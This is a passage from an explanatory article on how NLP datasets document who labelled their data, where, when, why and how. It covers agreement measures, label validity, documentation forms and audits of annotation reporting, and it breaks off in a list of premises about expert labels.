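# Provenance documentation for NLP annotation: who labelled the data, where, when, why and how, and what a benchmark can then be trusted for

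## What annotation, gold labels and provenance are

In natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language, annotation means labelling a text, scoring it or marking spans in it according to instructions. An annotator, who may be a person or a model, might label an online comment a threat or grade a summary's fluency from 1 to 5. Researchers use annotated texts to train and test systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled test items and a metric that developers use to compare systems. An item's gold label is the label that the benchmark treats as correct.

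A gold label records someone's judgement, so the meaning of a benchmark score depends on who made that judgement and how they reached it. A provenance record states who labelled the data, where, when, why and how. This record matters because datasets are used far from the people who made them. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, trace scientific and ethical problems in NLP to the use of data from certain populations to develop technology for others.

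### From a raw post to a gold label

Suppose a team wants to test software that detects threats of violence in comments on news videos, and one comment reads, "Somebody should pay this guy a visit."

Before a text can be labelled, someone has to choose it for the dataset. Bender and Friedman call this person the curator, whether they pick texts one at a time or through search terms. A curator looking for something rare has good reason not to sample at random. For one collection of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, the researchers searched Twitter for contentious terms, some of them suggested by members of feminist Facebook groups, and added the timelines of some people who used those terms often. This kind of search finds plenty of hate speech to label, but it tends to miss hate speech that avoids the terms, and the share of hateful tweets in the collection can't be used to estimate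 the share on Twitter.

Then the team prepares the text and decides how much of it an annotator will see. These choices can affect the labels. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. One interviewee had asked crowd workers (people recruited online for short paid tasks, usually without training in the subject) to judge how clear websites' terms of service were. Removing the HTML risked losing bold type and font size, which affect clarity, but keeping it risked making the text hard to read. Another interviewee's team, labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, chose to label whole exchanges rather than single sentences because that would raise agreement between annotators. As a result, a stereotype repeated three times in an exchange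 counted only once. For the video comment, the team must similarly decide whether to show annotators the comment alone or with the thread above it.

The instructions, usually called guidelines or a codebook, define "threat" and settle the hard cases the team can foresee, such as whether it counts if the writer merely hopes that someone else will be violent. The guidelines for marking sentence structure in the Penn Treebank, a much-used collection of parsed English, run to more than 300 pages. Titov warns in a University of Edinburgh lecture that even with guidelines that long, annotators press the wrong button, skip the context, forget a detail or meet a case that nobody foresaw.

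Several annotators now label the comment without seeing one another's answers, because the team wants to know whether the instructions lead different readers to the same label. Agreement among annotators who have conferred is poor evidence of that. The annotators may be crowd workers, language models, or expert annotators, meaning people with knowledge relevant to the labels (here, perhaps, of how threats are worded in a particular community). All ten of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees reported having to decide what kind of annotator to use.

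If two annotators label a comment "threat" and a third labels it "no threat", the team can merge the labels by a rule, which is called aggregation, or have people settle the disagreement, which is called adjudication. Under a majority vote, a common aggregation rule, the comment becomes a threat. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) adjudicated their own labels in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, when they catalogued how NLP papers describe annotation. Two annotators worked independently, the team compared their labels, the annotators discussed the differences, and a third annotator settled any that remained. Labelling 41 papers this way took staff time worth about €6,300. Either method can produce a gold label for an item that has no single right answer. Several of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some items in their data were truly ambiguous, but needed one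 gold label for the downstream task.

Finally, the team releases the texts and labels. If it publishes only the merged label, nobody can later recover the two-to-one split. A developer runs a system on the texts and compares its output with the gold labels. If the system does not flag "Somebody should pay this guy a visit", the developer records a miss, and would do so even if the outvoted annotator were right.

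The usual measures for a task like this are simple shares:

- Precision is the share of items a system flags that truly belong to the class.
- Recall is the share of items truly in the class that the system flags.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that truly belong to the class.

Suppose 10 of 100 comments are threats, and a system flags 12 comments, of which 8 are threats. Precision is 8/12, or 0.67, recall is 8/10, or 0.80, and prevalence is 0.10. Improving precision tends to lower recall, and vice versa. GATE's *Performance Evaluation of Language Analysers*, a chapter in the user guide to a text-processing toolkit, points out that a system can reach perfect recall by flagging everything; the right balance between the two measures depends on what the system is for. In practice, "truly" in all three definitions means "according to the gold labels", because the developer has no other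 standard to count against.

### Agreement, and how to correct it for chance

Teams need annotation because the right answers aren't already available, so they have no key to check their annotators' work against. Instead, they measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent annotators give the same label, usually corrected for chance.

The correction matters most when one label is much commoner than the other. Take 100 posts and two annotators, A and B, who label each post "threat" or "no threat":

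| | B: threat | B: no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: threat | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: no threat | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 posts, a raw agreement of 0.90. But each of them says "no threat" nine times in ten, and two people who did that at random, without reading a word, would agree most of the time. Both would say "threat" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the posts and both would say "no threat" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, which makes a chance agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient that Jacob Cohen published in 1960, takes that out:

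kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The annotators could have agreed on up to 18 percentage points more than chance, and they achieved 8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. In the table, at least one annotator saw a threat in 15 posts, and they agreed on only 5 of those.

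Kappa also varies with how common each label is. If the same two annotators had agreed on 45 threats and 45 non-threats, and their disagreements on the other 10 had been split evenly, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80. Kappa can become unstable when a label is very rare. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that allows for missing labels and any number of annotators. Alpha was negative for one item in their scheme, whether a paper reports its annotators' nation of origin. They attribute this to the small number of positive cases rather than to real disagreement. GATE recommends reporting agreement on each category separately alongside kappa, which would reveal the 5 out of 15 above. Many papers describe the coefficient with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but the thresholds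 for those words are not universally accepted, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures.

Kappa doesn't suit some tasks. When annotators mark every person's name in an article, there is no definite number of "non-names" they could have agreed on, so chance agreement has no clear value. Teams then treat one annotator's spans as the gold standard, score the other's against them, and report precision and recall.

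There is some dispute over whether agreement between human annotators limits how well a machine can perform. GATE treats it as a ceiling, arguing that a computer is unlikely to do "correctly" what two humans can't agree on. James cites work against using agreement as a hard limit, and the results of Kunilovskaya and colleagues support that objection. Their best model agreed with individual annotators at an alpha of 0.602, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.585. Individual annotators make slips that a system need not repeat.

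A kappa of 0.44 does not show why the annotators split on ten posts. Harvey and colleagues distinguish several causes that look identical in the table. An annotator may have ignored the instructions, the instructions may not cover veiled threats, or a post may be impossible to judge without its thread. The annotators may also differ in what they find threatening. This is label variation, which means disagreement that reflects real differences of judgement rather than mistakes. Retraining the annotators might fix the first problem, but it would not help with a post that lacks its context.

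### Reliable labels can be wrong

Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that repeating the annotation would give much the same labels. A full check would also test whether the same annotator gives the same label a month later, but Harvey and colleagues cite a count of just 56 papers that report doing so, out of more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. Label validity is a separate property, the degree to which labels capture what they are said to capture. In *All that glitters*, Borin illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which untrained annotators receive a manual that is clear, explicit and false. They follow it and agree with one another, but their labels are wrong.

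In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) had four people label 1,851 tweets with images for signs of aggression. The tweets came from the network of a young gang member in Chicago. Two of the annotators were social-work graduate students whom the researchers had trained. A local violence-prevention organisation picked the other two, both Chicagoans, for their knowledge of the area's language and gang activity. The students agreed on 94% of the tweets, but both missed the significance of hand gestures. The local experts could distinguish "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. They labelled 13% and 20% of the tweets as aggressive, compared with the students' 3% and 5%.

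Correcting for chance would have shown weak agreement here, because the students used the label so seldom that their kappa is only about 0.23. But a team that studied their disagreements would have ended up discussing handguns, the feature most closely tied to them. It would have missed the gestures, which caused no detectable conflict because neither student treated them as a sign of aggression. Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-expert annotators would probably not have revealed the problem either.

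The local experts' labels can't be treated as an answer key. The two experts disagreed on 13% of the tweets, admitted some mistakes, and may have leaned towards "aggression" because a missed threat could get someone they know killed. But their interviews do show that the students lacked information on which the right label sometimes depended.

Two groups of annotators can also each have high reliability while measuring different things. SummEval is a benchmark of 1,600 machine-written summaries, each rated on the same scales by three people whom its makers counted as experts and by five crowd workers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, estimated how reliable each panel's average rating was. For coherence, the reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd. But the correlation between the two panels' averages was 0.04, so they were evidently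 not measuring the same thing.

The choice of annotators directly affects scores. Narayanan had a language model rate the same summaries, and its ratings correlated at 0.55 on average with the experts' and at 0.04 with the crowd's. A developer could therefore report the model as a decent judge of summaries or a useless one, depending on who supplied the gold labels. The crowd's ratings varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, which makes them a poor basis for ranking systems, though Narayanan does not call either panel right. The experts, unlike the crowd, had a second round in which they could see one another's scores, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Narayanan could compare the panels only because SummEval released their ratings separately. One redistributed version has only a single averaged score for each summary.

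### What provenance means here

*PROV-DM*, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. For a benchmark, the most important of these activities is labelling.

"Provenance" can also mean a dataset's chain of copies and licences. An appendix to Narayanan's paper, headed "Data provenance and verification", uses the word this way. It explains that the official SummEval download had come to require a login, that the analysis used a mirrored copy, and that the mirror's licence could not grant rights in the underlying news articles. Anyone who wants to reuse the data needs that history, but it won't help them judge whether the crowd workers understood "coherence" as the experts did.

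A provenance record gives readers evidence for judging the quality of labels, but it is not a quality score, and a full record can describe poor labels. Patton and colleagues document their students' training in detail, including a week of observing Twitter users and 100 practice posts with feedback, yet the students still misread the gestures. A gap in the record does not prove bad work either. Kunilovskaya and colleagues decline to treat a missing detail as a sign that the step never happened. For this reason, McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, tell dataset makers to state explicitly when something is unknown.

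A gap does remove the support for particular conclusions, and each of the five questions protects a different one:

- Who gave the labels? If the record leaves this out, a reader can't infer that the annotators knew enough to recognise the property, and "no aggression" may only mean that nobody in the room could read the gesture.
- Where did the annotators live, and where did the texts come from? Without both, there are no grounds for assuming that people in another country or community would label the same texts the same way.
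- When did people write the texts, and when did annotators label them? A good score on undated material doesn't license the claim that a system will cope with what people are posting now.
- Why did the team collect the labels? A reader who doesn't know the intended use can't conclude that a high score makes a system fit for some other decision, where a missed threat might cost far more than a false alarm.
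- How did the team get from separate judgements to one gold label? An agreement of 0.90 supports a claim of reliability only if the annotators worked independently, and the number is the same if they sat together and conferred.

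## The questions a provenance record asks, and how often papers answer them

Researchers have published several forms for documenting a dataset and its labels. Each was designed for a particular problem, which largely explains which of the five questions it covers.

### The main forms

Bender and Friedman proposed the data statement in 2018 because NLP researchers usually explained their labelling procedure but wrote little about the people behind the data. A typical paper identified its annotators only as experts or crowd workers. Two surveys of conference papers found that 33% to 81% did not name the language studied, and the unnamed language always appeared to be English.

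A data statement focuses on language and people. The dataset's makers explain why they chose the texts and identify the language variety with both a standard code and a prose description (for example, English as spoken in Palo Alto, California). They also describe who wrote or spoke the texts, when and where, and for what audience. They give the age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training of the annotators and guideline writers. If they built the dataset from older ones, they append the older statements. Anyone who later uses the data in a paper includes a summary of 60 to 100 words, so that the paper's readers can learn whose language the results are based on.

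A data statement records when and where the texts were produced, but Bender and Friedman's 2018 form has no entry for when or where the annotators worked, how many people labelled each item or how the team settled disagreements. They may have left out the annotation procedure because papers already tended to describe it.

The datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues published in 2021, is a questionnaire for all kinds of machine-learning data. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, list its main topics as motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, distribution, maintenance, and legal and ethical considerations. It is strongest on the dataset's purpose, since the makers state why they created it and which tasks people should not use it for. They also state when they collected the data and whether the contents date from the same period, because a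 recent collection may consist of old news articles. The datasheet gives less attention to labelling. When Winata and colleagues compared several forms, they credited the datasheet with covering how a dataset is created and used, but not its annotation or guidelines.

Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, wrote a form specifically for crowdsourced labels. They objected to the habit of treating crowd workers as interchangeable, when people with different backgrounds and experience can label the same text differently. Their 25 questions follow the work through five stages:

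- **Task formulation.** The makers identify the subjective parts of the task and what they assumed about annotators. They give the exact instructions, explain how they chose and tested the wording, and state whether they warned annotators of any risks.
- **Selecting annotators.** They explain whose perspectives they sought or screened out, and how. They report any statistics on the pool's make-up, and consider whether it includes the communities that a model trained on the data would affect.
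- **Platform and infrastructure.** They name the platform, give their reasons for choosing it, and report the pay and how annotators could communicate with them.
- **Analysis and evaluation.** They define quality and explain how they assessed it, report any analysis of disagreement, and state how the individual answers relate to the released labels.
- **Release and maintenance.** They say whether they expect the labels to change, which changes in conditions or definitions would make the dataset less useful, and whether annotators can withdraw their data.

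Díaz and colleagues fill in the form for an imaginary set of 20,000 tweets labelled for toxicity. The dataset's makers recruit people who have experienced online harassment, and reject anyone who fails to mark several tweets the team considers plainly toxic. They add that annotators with this experience may be more likely to call a tweet toxic. A reader who knows this won't mistake the labels for the judgement of the average Twitter user.

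The last stage covers in some detail how labels can become outdated, for example when new slang appears or an institution revises a legal or medical definition that the annotators applied. But the form has no question about when the annotators labelled the data, so a reader could learn what would make the labels outdated without learning how old they are.

*Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022) adapts the datasheet for medical data, based on interviews with 21 experts. Several interviewees found it hard to discover how a dataset's labels were produced. The form separates "gold standard" labels, which rest on evidence such as a biopsy that confirms a cancer, from proxy labels, which researchers compute from whatever the records contain. A proxy label depends on the definition they choose, and acute kidney injury, for example, has several definitions. One interviewee asked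 whether a heart attack is defined by a blood test or by symptoms, and warned that such choices can exclude women and ethnic minorities. Dataset makers who use proxies must state their definition, the data fields behind it, and the proportion of the data that has gold standard labels.

"Gold standard" is narrower here than "gold label", which covers any label that a benchmark treats as correct. By the Healthsheet distinction, many gold labels in NLP are proxies. Bender and Friedman give the examples of star ratings that stand in for a review's sentiment and the hashtag #sarcasm, which researchers have used to find sarcastic tweets. The writers labelled these texts themselves, for their own reasons and without instructions.

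Healthsheet has the most thorough list of these forms for labels that people assign. It covers the number of labellers, their countries of residence and origin, their years of experience, the guidelines, the number of labels per item, agreement, the handling of disagreement, the time spent and the pay. But when Rostamzadeh and colleagues tried the form on MIMIC-III, a database of 46,520 hospital patients, they had to leave this part blank because the database comes without labels. Other researchers add their own for particular tasks. A benchmark can therefore have well-documented patient data but undocumented labels, unless whoever adds the labels writes a second provenance record.

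Winata and colleagues designed DataRubrics, a form for reviewers of dataset papers. Under "annotations", the reviewer decides whether the labels came from one expert, several experts, one non-expert, several non-experts, an AI model or some other automatic process. "Expert" includes members of the group that the task concerns. The reviewer also notes whether the guidelines contain instructions, scoring rubrics and examples, and must give a reason for each answer and cite the passage that supports it.

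Conferences also use checklists. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs many of the field's main conferences, introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022 to prompt authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues trace it to a checklist that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced in 2021. In 2025, Winata and colleagues described the ACL forms as encouraged but not required. By then, the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks required a checklist and a machine-readable description of the data, while ICML and ICLR, two other large machine-learning conferences, required neither a checklist nor a datasheet.

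The table matches the five questions to the fields in each form.

| | Data statement | Datasheet | CrowdWorkSheets | Healthsheet | DataRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who labelled? | Demographics, native language, training | People involved in collection, and their pay | How the makers chose annotators; make-up of the pool; pay | Number, demographics, experience, pay | Experts, non-experts, AI model or automatic process |
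| Where? | Place of the texts only | No specific field | Whether affected communities are in the pool | Labellers' countries; country of collection | Languages covered only |
| When? | Time of the texts only | Period of collection; age of the contents | What could make labels outdated | Period of collection | No field |
| Why? | Reasons for choosing the texts | Purpose; unsuitable tasks | Intended context; limits on use | Purpose; discouraged uses | Role in training or testing |
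| How? | No field for the procedure | Preprocessing; labelling software | Instructions; disagreement; link between individual and final labels | Gold standard or proxy; guidelines; agreement; merging | Instructions, rubrics, examples; quality checks |

The data statement covers "how" poorly, and the datasheet includes little about who the annotators were or where they lived. CrowdWorkSheets and Healthsheet are weakest on "when", while DataRubrics lacks both "where" and "when". None of the five has a field for the labelling date. A team that wants to answer all five questions has to combine forms and add that date itself.

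### Records for a dataset, an annotator and a single item

These forms mostly describe a dataset as a whole. As a good example, Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce the description from a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues on detecting online attacks in social media from Singapore. Haber's team recruited 14 annotators through a freelance platform, then screened and trained them. Eleven were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one did not say. All lived mainly in their own countries. Twelve were native or near-native speakers of Indonesian, and six had at least intermediate Malay. Three people labelled each of 15,000 comments, and all three agreed on whether the comment was an attack in 49.4% of cases.

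From this, a reader can see that probably none of the annotators lived in Singapore, and can ask whether that matters for the local slang. But these totals don't show whether the three people who labelled a particular Malay comment could read it well. Checking that requires a record of each annotator's languages, under an anonymous code, and a record of which annotators labelled each item.

Muthu and Shalen (2026) designed *VIDS*, a medical imaging standard, to document "who annotated what, when, with what tool, and to what quality standard", which covers much of "who", "when" and "how". Each annotated scan comes with a small file. In their example, the file records that "radiologist_001", a board-certified doctor with eight years' experience, marked a nodule on 15 March 2026. The work took 18 minutes in the program 3D Slicer, and a senior radiologist approved the result. The provenance fields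 do not cover the intended use or the instructions.

A program checks each dataset against up to 21 rules, but for provenance the file need only give the annotator's name or code and either a date or a tool. "Radiologist_001, 3D Slicer" would pass without a date. Muthu and Shalen deliberately kept the minimum low, because even a sparse record lets a buyer or reviewer see what is missing and ask for more.

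Their demonstration dataset passes all 21 rules, but its files do not identify which radiologist drew which outline. To build it, they converted 100 chest scans from an older collection whose radiologists were anonymous, and they entered "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel" as the annotator rather than invent details. A file for every item may therefore only repeat what is known about the dataset as a whole.

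The same approach suits text. Here is a short dataset record for an invented collection of 6,000 comments on news videos:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who? | Six crowd workers without moderation experience, and three people who had each moderated video comments for at least two years. All are native English speakers. |
| Where? | Comments come from the video pages of UK news channels; the commenters' countries are unknown. All annotators lived in the UK. |
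| When? | Comments: March to August 2025. Labels: 3 to 21 November 2025. |
| Why? | To test software that sends possible threats to a human moderator. Not for removing comments automatically. |
| How? | Two crowd workers and one moderator labelled each comment independently, with its thread in view, using guidelines version 1.2 (attached). Majority vote set the gold label. Alpha before merging was 0.58. No model suggested labels; whether annotators consulted one is unknown. |

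The item record for "Somebody should pay this guy a visit" adds the individual judgements:

| Annotator | Label | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | No threat | 5 November 2025 |
| A5 | Threat | 6 November 2025 |
| A8 | Threat | 5 November 2025 |
| Gold label | Threat (2 of 3) | |

A separate annotator file would show that A8 is one of the moderators, with no more personal detail than privacy allows. An Australian developer could learn from the dataset record alone that nobody in Australia labelled the comments. With the other two files, the developer could also score a system against only the moderators' labels, or check whether its mistakes fall mainly on comments the annotators disagreed on. If the team later discovered that A5 had misread the guidelines, it could remove that person's 2,000 labels and keep the rest.

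### What authors report

Kunilovskaya and colleagues carried out the largest audit of how NLP papers describe annotation. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from six ACL publication venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms, such as "manual annotation" and "crowdsourcing". Of the 1,995 papers they found, 1,603 contained human annotation that they could analyse. They counted each annotation task separately, 2,667 in all, because one paper may use students to build a dataset and crowd workers to judge a system's output. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to fill in 26 categories for every task from the full text of each paper.

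The table gives the share of tasks for which authors reported each detail. Some figures come from adding up the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Detail | All years | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 90.4% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Expertise | 86.5% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Number of items | 86.0% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| Annotators per item | 64.8% | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Total annotators | 63.0% | 49.5% | 68.4% |
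| Pay, or that the work was unpaid | 55.9% | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Guidelines released | 34.1% | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training | 18.7% | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Country of residence | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 6.2% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Papers usually report the type of annotator and the size of the job. They much less often include the information needed to judge whether the annotators understood the texts and the task. Guidelines counted as released only if someone could use them to repeat the annotation, and about two-thirds of tasks did not meet this standard.

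The figure for expertise overstates how often authors report it, because it includes 1,061 tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge, whether or not the authors had described their annotators' knowledge. Authors stated a level of expertise for 1,245 tasks, which is 47% of the total, or 78% if we exclude the tasks classified as needing none. That classification can also be wrong. For example, someone who has never heard of throwing down a gang sign might think that labelling tweets for aggression needs only general knowledge of the language.

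Reporting was no better overall in papers where the labels depend on social judgement, as with hate speech, stance or humour, though one might expect more detail about annotators there. These papers mentioned language background slightly more often than others did, but fewer than 35% stated whether annotators were native speakers, and they omitted expertise more often.

Papers also document disagreement poorly. The model found no agreement measure for about 60% of all tasks, though this includes tasks with only one annotator, where agreement can't be measured. It found no method of settling disagreements for 76%, which includes tasks where teams averaged the ratings. Teams kept the spread of labels as the final answer, instead of choosing one label, in only 14 of the 2,667 tasks.

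None of the audit's 26 categories is a date, so it can't show how often papers report when the labelling took place. The minimum that Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend for future papers covers recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, pay, workload, quality control and guidelines, but not the date. On "why", they recorded only whether a team was building a resource, judging a system's output or measuring human performance, which is too broad to show what decision the labels should support.

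### Scoring a paper's reporting

To compare tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues devised the Reportage Score:

Reportage Score = number of applicable details reported / number of applicable details

They expect ten details for every task, including recruitment, training, guidelines and pay. They expect six more, such as annotator agreement and the screening of crowd workers, only where relevant. For subjective tasks, they also expect the annotators' age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation.

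Suppose a paper on threats reports five of the ten universal details and nothing about its annotators' backgrounds. Leaving aside the six conditional details, it would score 5/10, or 0.50, if the task counted as ordinary. Because threats are subjective, the five background details also count, and the score falls to 5/15, or 0.33. The adjustment makes sense, but every detail has equal weight, so reporting the annotators' ages raises the score as much as releasing the guidelines, even where age makes no difference to the labels.

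Papers that created datasets scored consistently higher for reporting throughout the period than papers that asked people to judge a model's output. The second group more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. The purpose of the annotation was a much better predictor of whether a paper reported quality control than the year of publication. These omissions matter because human judgements often support a paper's main claim that one system is better than another. When a developer reports both a benchmark score and a human evaluation, the human evaluation will often be harder to check.

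Kunilovskaya and colleagues also examined whether reporting improved when the ACL checklist arrived in 2022. They fitted a trend to the earlier scores and compared the later scores with its projection. Scores had risen steadily from 2018 to 2021. The immediate improvement in 2022 was modest, and progress afterwards was slower than before.

This is consistent with the table. Papers released their guidelines roughly twice as often in the second period, but the rate was already rising before 2022, so comparing the averages before and after can't show that the checklist caused the increase. Papers reported some details less often after 2022, such as the number of annotators per item.

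One possible explanation for the slowdown is that the checklist formalised habits researchers were already adopting, perhaps because of the earlier NeurIPS checklist. Reporting in ACL and NAACL papers started well behind reporting at EMNLP, a third main conference, but had largely caught up by the time all three levelled off, so the checklist may have helped make reporting more uniform. The growing number of model evaluations, whose reporting is poorer, can't fully explain the slowdown, because reporting on new datasets levelled off at about the same time. The study had no comparable group of authors who never saw a checklist, so it can't establish what effect the checklist had.

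The percentages need some caution because the model's answers matched the adjudicated labels for 97% of tasks on gender, but only 59% on recruitment and 53% on expertise. Human annotators agreed with each other on expertise only 52% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably comes from vague writing in the papers. These figures overstate the error in the reporting rates, since a model that records "medium" expertise instead of "high" still correctly counts expertise as reported.

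Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their choice of papers may also make their rates optimistic for the field as a whole. Authors who mention annotation in their title or abstract may take more care to describe it. They compared their collection with a random sample of 3,000 papers, of which 1,085 contained usable annotation. Where the two differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points, with extremes of 16 and 18 points in opposite directions. These gaps are too small to undo the contrast between recruitment at 90% and training at 19%, but they make a difference of two or three points meaningless.

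### What the makers of well-known benchmarks report

The most widely used benchmarks document their annotators less well. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) audited the papers, web pages and code repositories of 16 evaluation resources. Eleven were text benchmarks, including MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). The other five were collections of captioned images. Two annotators scored each resource on six criteria, giving 0 if the information was absent, 1 if the documentation mentioned it and 2 if a reader could inspect it, for example in a data field or a written protocol.

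Nine of the 16 resources (56.2%) included some information about the annotators, but none in a form that Nayeem and Rafiei considered open to inspection. By contrast, all 16 had inspectable information about where their content came from, such as examinations, Wikipedia or Reddit. All 16 also mentioned the intended users or setting, but never precisely enough to earn a 2. A reader can therefore usually trace the texts in these benchmarks, but can't check who decided the right answers or whom the scores are supposed to represent.

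Even fewer of the 16, only four, mentioned spelling, date and measurement conventions. These conventions can affect scores directly. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and rewrote them with a different spelling, date format or time format. The official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%, although the answers meant the same thing. The test was small, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 92 percentage points, but even 36 points is far larger than the usual gap between competing systems.

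Muthu and Shalen applied a stricter test to four public collections of medical images. They awarded up to five points for provenance: the annotator's identity, the annotator's credentials, the tool, the date and a documented review. The average score was 0.4. The best collection scored 1 and two scored 0. The scores are low partly because the people who wrote the standard chose the criteria and gave full credit only for machine-readable information. The criteria also fit one collection badly, because its labels came from software that processed radiologists' reports and not from a human annotator whose credentials could be recorded.

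The three audits are compatible, although their rates range from 90% to almost zero. Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave a paper credit for naming a broad type of annotator, while the other two teams also looked for details that a reader could check or a computer could read. The samples differ too, so the figures are not evidence that reporting is getting worse. Reporting annotators can mean anything from writing the single word "students" to providing a dated entry for every label.

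### Do the forms only produce form-filling?

Winata and colleagues argue that documentation checks risk becoming formalities because authors can give vague answers and reviewers often lack the time or guidance to question them. Conference checklists typically accept "yes", "no" or "N/A", which can't describe a dataset that people and a model labelled together. Winata and colleagues also say that few people read datasheets. Rostamzadeh and colleagues noted in 2022 that the original datasheet paper had 574 citations, but that very few of the citing authors had produced a datasheet.

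Winata and colleagues found that dataset papers accepted and rejected by NeurIPS described their guidelines about equally often. They take this as a sign that the conference's policy reaches all authors, but it could also mean that reviewers pay little attention to guidelines when deciding what to accept.

However, filling in a form can make someone look at the data properly. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite a team that found thousands of duplicates and a marked imbalance between genres while writing a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train language models. One Healthsheet interviewee said that a team with good documentation also doesn't have to answer the same questions repeatedly. Others pointed out that researchers get little credit for documentation.

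The objection is strongest against boxes that anyone can tick without effort, and weaker against questions that require specific information. A "yes" beside "Did you describe your annotators?" gives a reviewer nothing to examine, whereas the attached guidelines, the dates of the work and the number of labels per person can be compared with the data. A program such as the VIDS validator can check that these entries exist, but not whether the guidelines were any good. Muthu and Shalen acknowledge that a bad dataset in their format is still bad, though they say the format makes this visible.

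Asking reviewers for evidence helps, but they can still misread vague papers. Winata and colleagues had experts apply DataRubrics to 100 NeurIPS papers, with a second expert checking each set of answers. The team then re-examined 100 of the resulting judgements about annotation and found that 26% were still wrong, with many of the errors coming from mistaking human labels for a model's. Specialists with a rubric can't always tell from a paper whether people or software did the labelling, and an ordinary reader is even less likely to. Authors could prevent this by stating in one sentence who or what labelled the data, and by giving the model's version and prompt if they used one.

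Auditors also have to decide how to record details that a paper omits. For quality checks, DataRubrics requires reviewers to record the checkers as non-experts if they find no information about them. This pushes authors to be explicit, but it probably makes counts of expert-checked datasets too low. Kunilovskaya and colleagues treat omitted details only as missing information, which is safer for anyone who wants to know what teams actually do. Neither approach protects against counts that are too high, because all of these audits rely on what authors chose to write and none observed the labelling.

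Missing details about annotators can also include facts that would change a reader's opinion of a result. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that researchers who evaluate a model's output often judge it themselves without reporting this. If so, some of the human evaluations with no named annotators were done by people with a stake in the outcome.

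## Who labelled: expertise, and when experts beat crowd workers

Papers that describe their annotators often call them experts, but the word covers very different people. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, count professional translators as experts and people who build translation software as non-experts. They note that earlier work had called this second group experts to distinguish them from crowd workers.

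### Four things called expertise

An annotator's expertise may be knowledge of the subject, training in the labelling scheme, command of the language, or experience of what they are judging. Annotators often have some of these without the others.

Four analysts labelled articles on microchip manufacturing for a 1993 evaluation of text-extraction software. They were trained in the labelling scheme and followed 40 pages of rules to enter details from the articles in a structured form. Will's *Comparing Human and Machine Performance for Natural Language Information Extraction* reports that they had between 6 and 30 years' experience as analysts but no expertise in making microchips. A specialist came to their meetings to settle technical questions. The analysts eventually knew the labelling task better than many of their supervisors, but this skill took months to develop. Between February and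 the summer, the disagreement rate between the two newest analysts fell from 42% to 36%, while the rate for the two who had started earlier barely changed.

Subject specialists may lack this training. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of difficult academic questions, some of which ask for the most plausible of several options. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that some outside reviewers misunderstood these questions and looked for published support for an answer to the open question, when they should have compared the options.

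People can know a language well without knowing linguistics or translation. Borin compares believing that native speakers can analyse their own grammar to believing that anyone with a human body must know medicine. The non-experts in Läubli and colleagues' study were native Chinese speakers who worked in an English-speaking country. They could read both languages but were not translators.

Otherwise well-prepared annotators can lack experience of what they are judging, like the social-work students who overlooked gang signs in Chicago. Such experience often goes with social background, but two people of the same age and race from the same city may differ in it.

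The argument that expert labels are more valid has three premises:

1. Knowledge settles the answer, so someone who knows more is more likely to give the right label.
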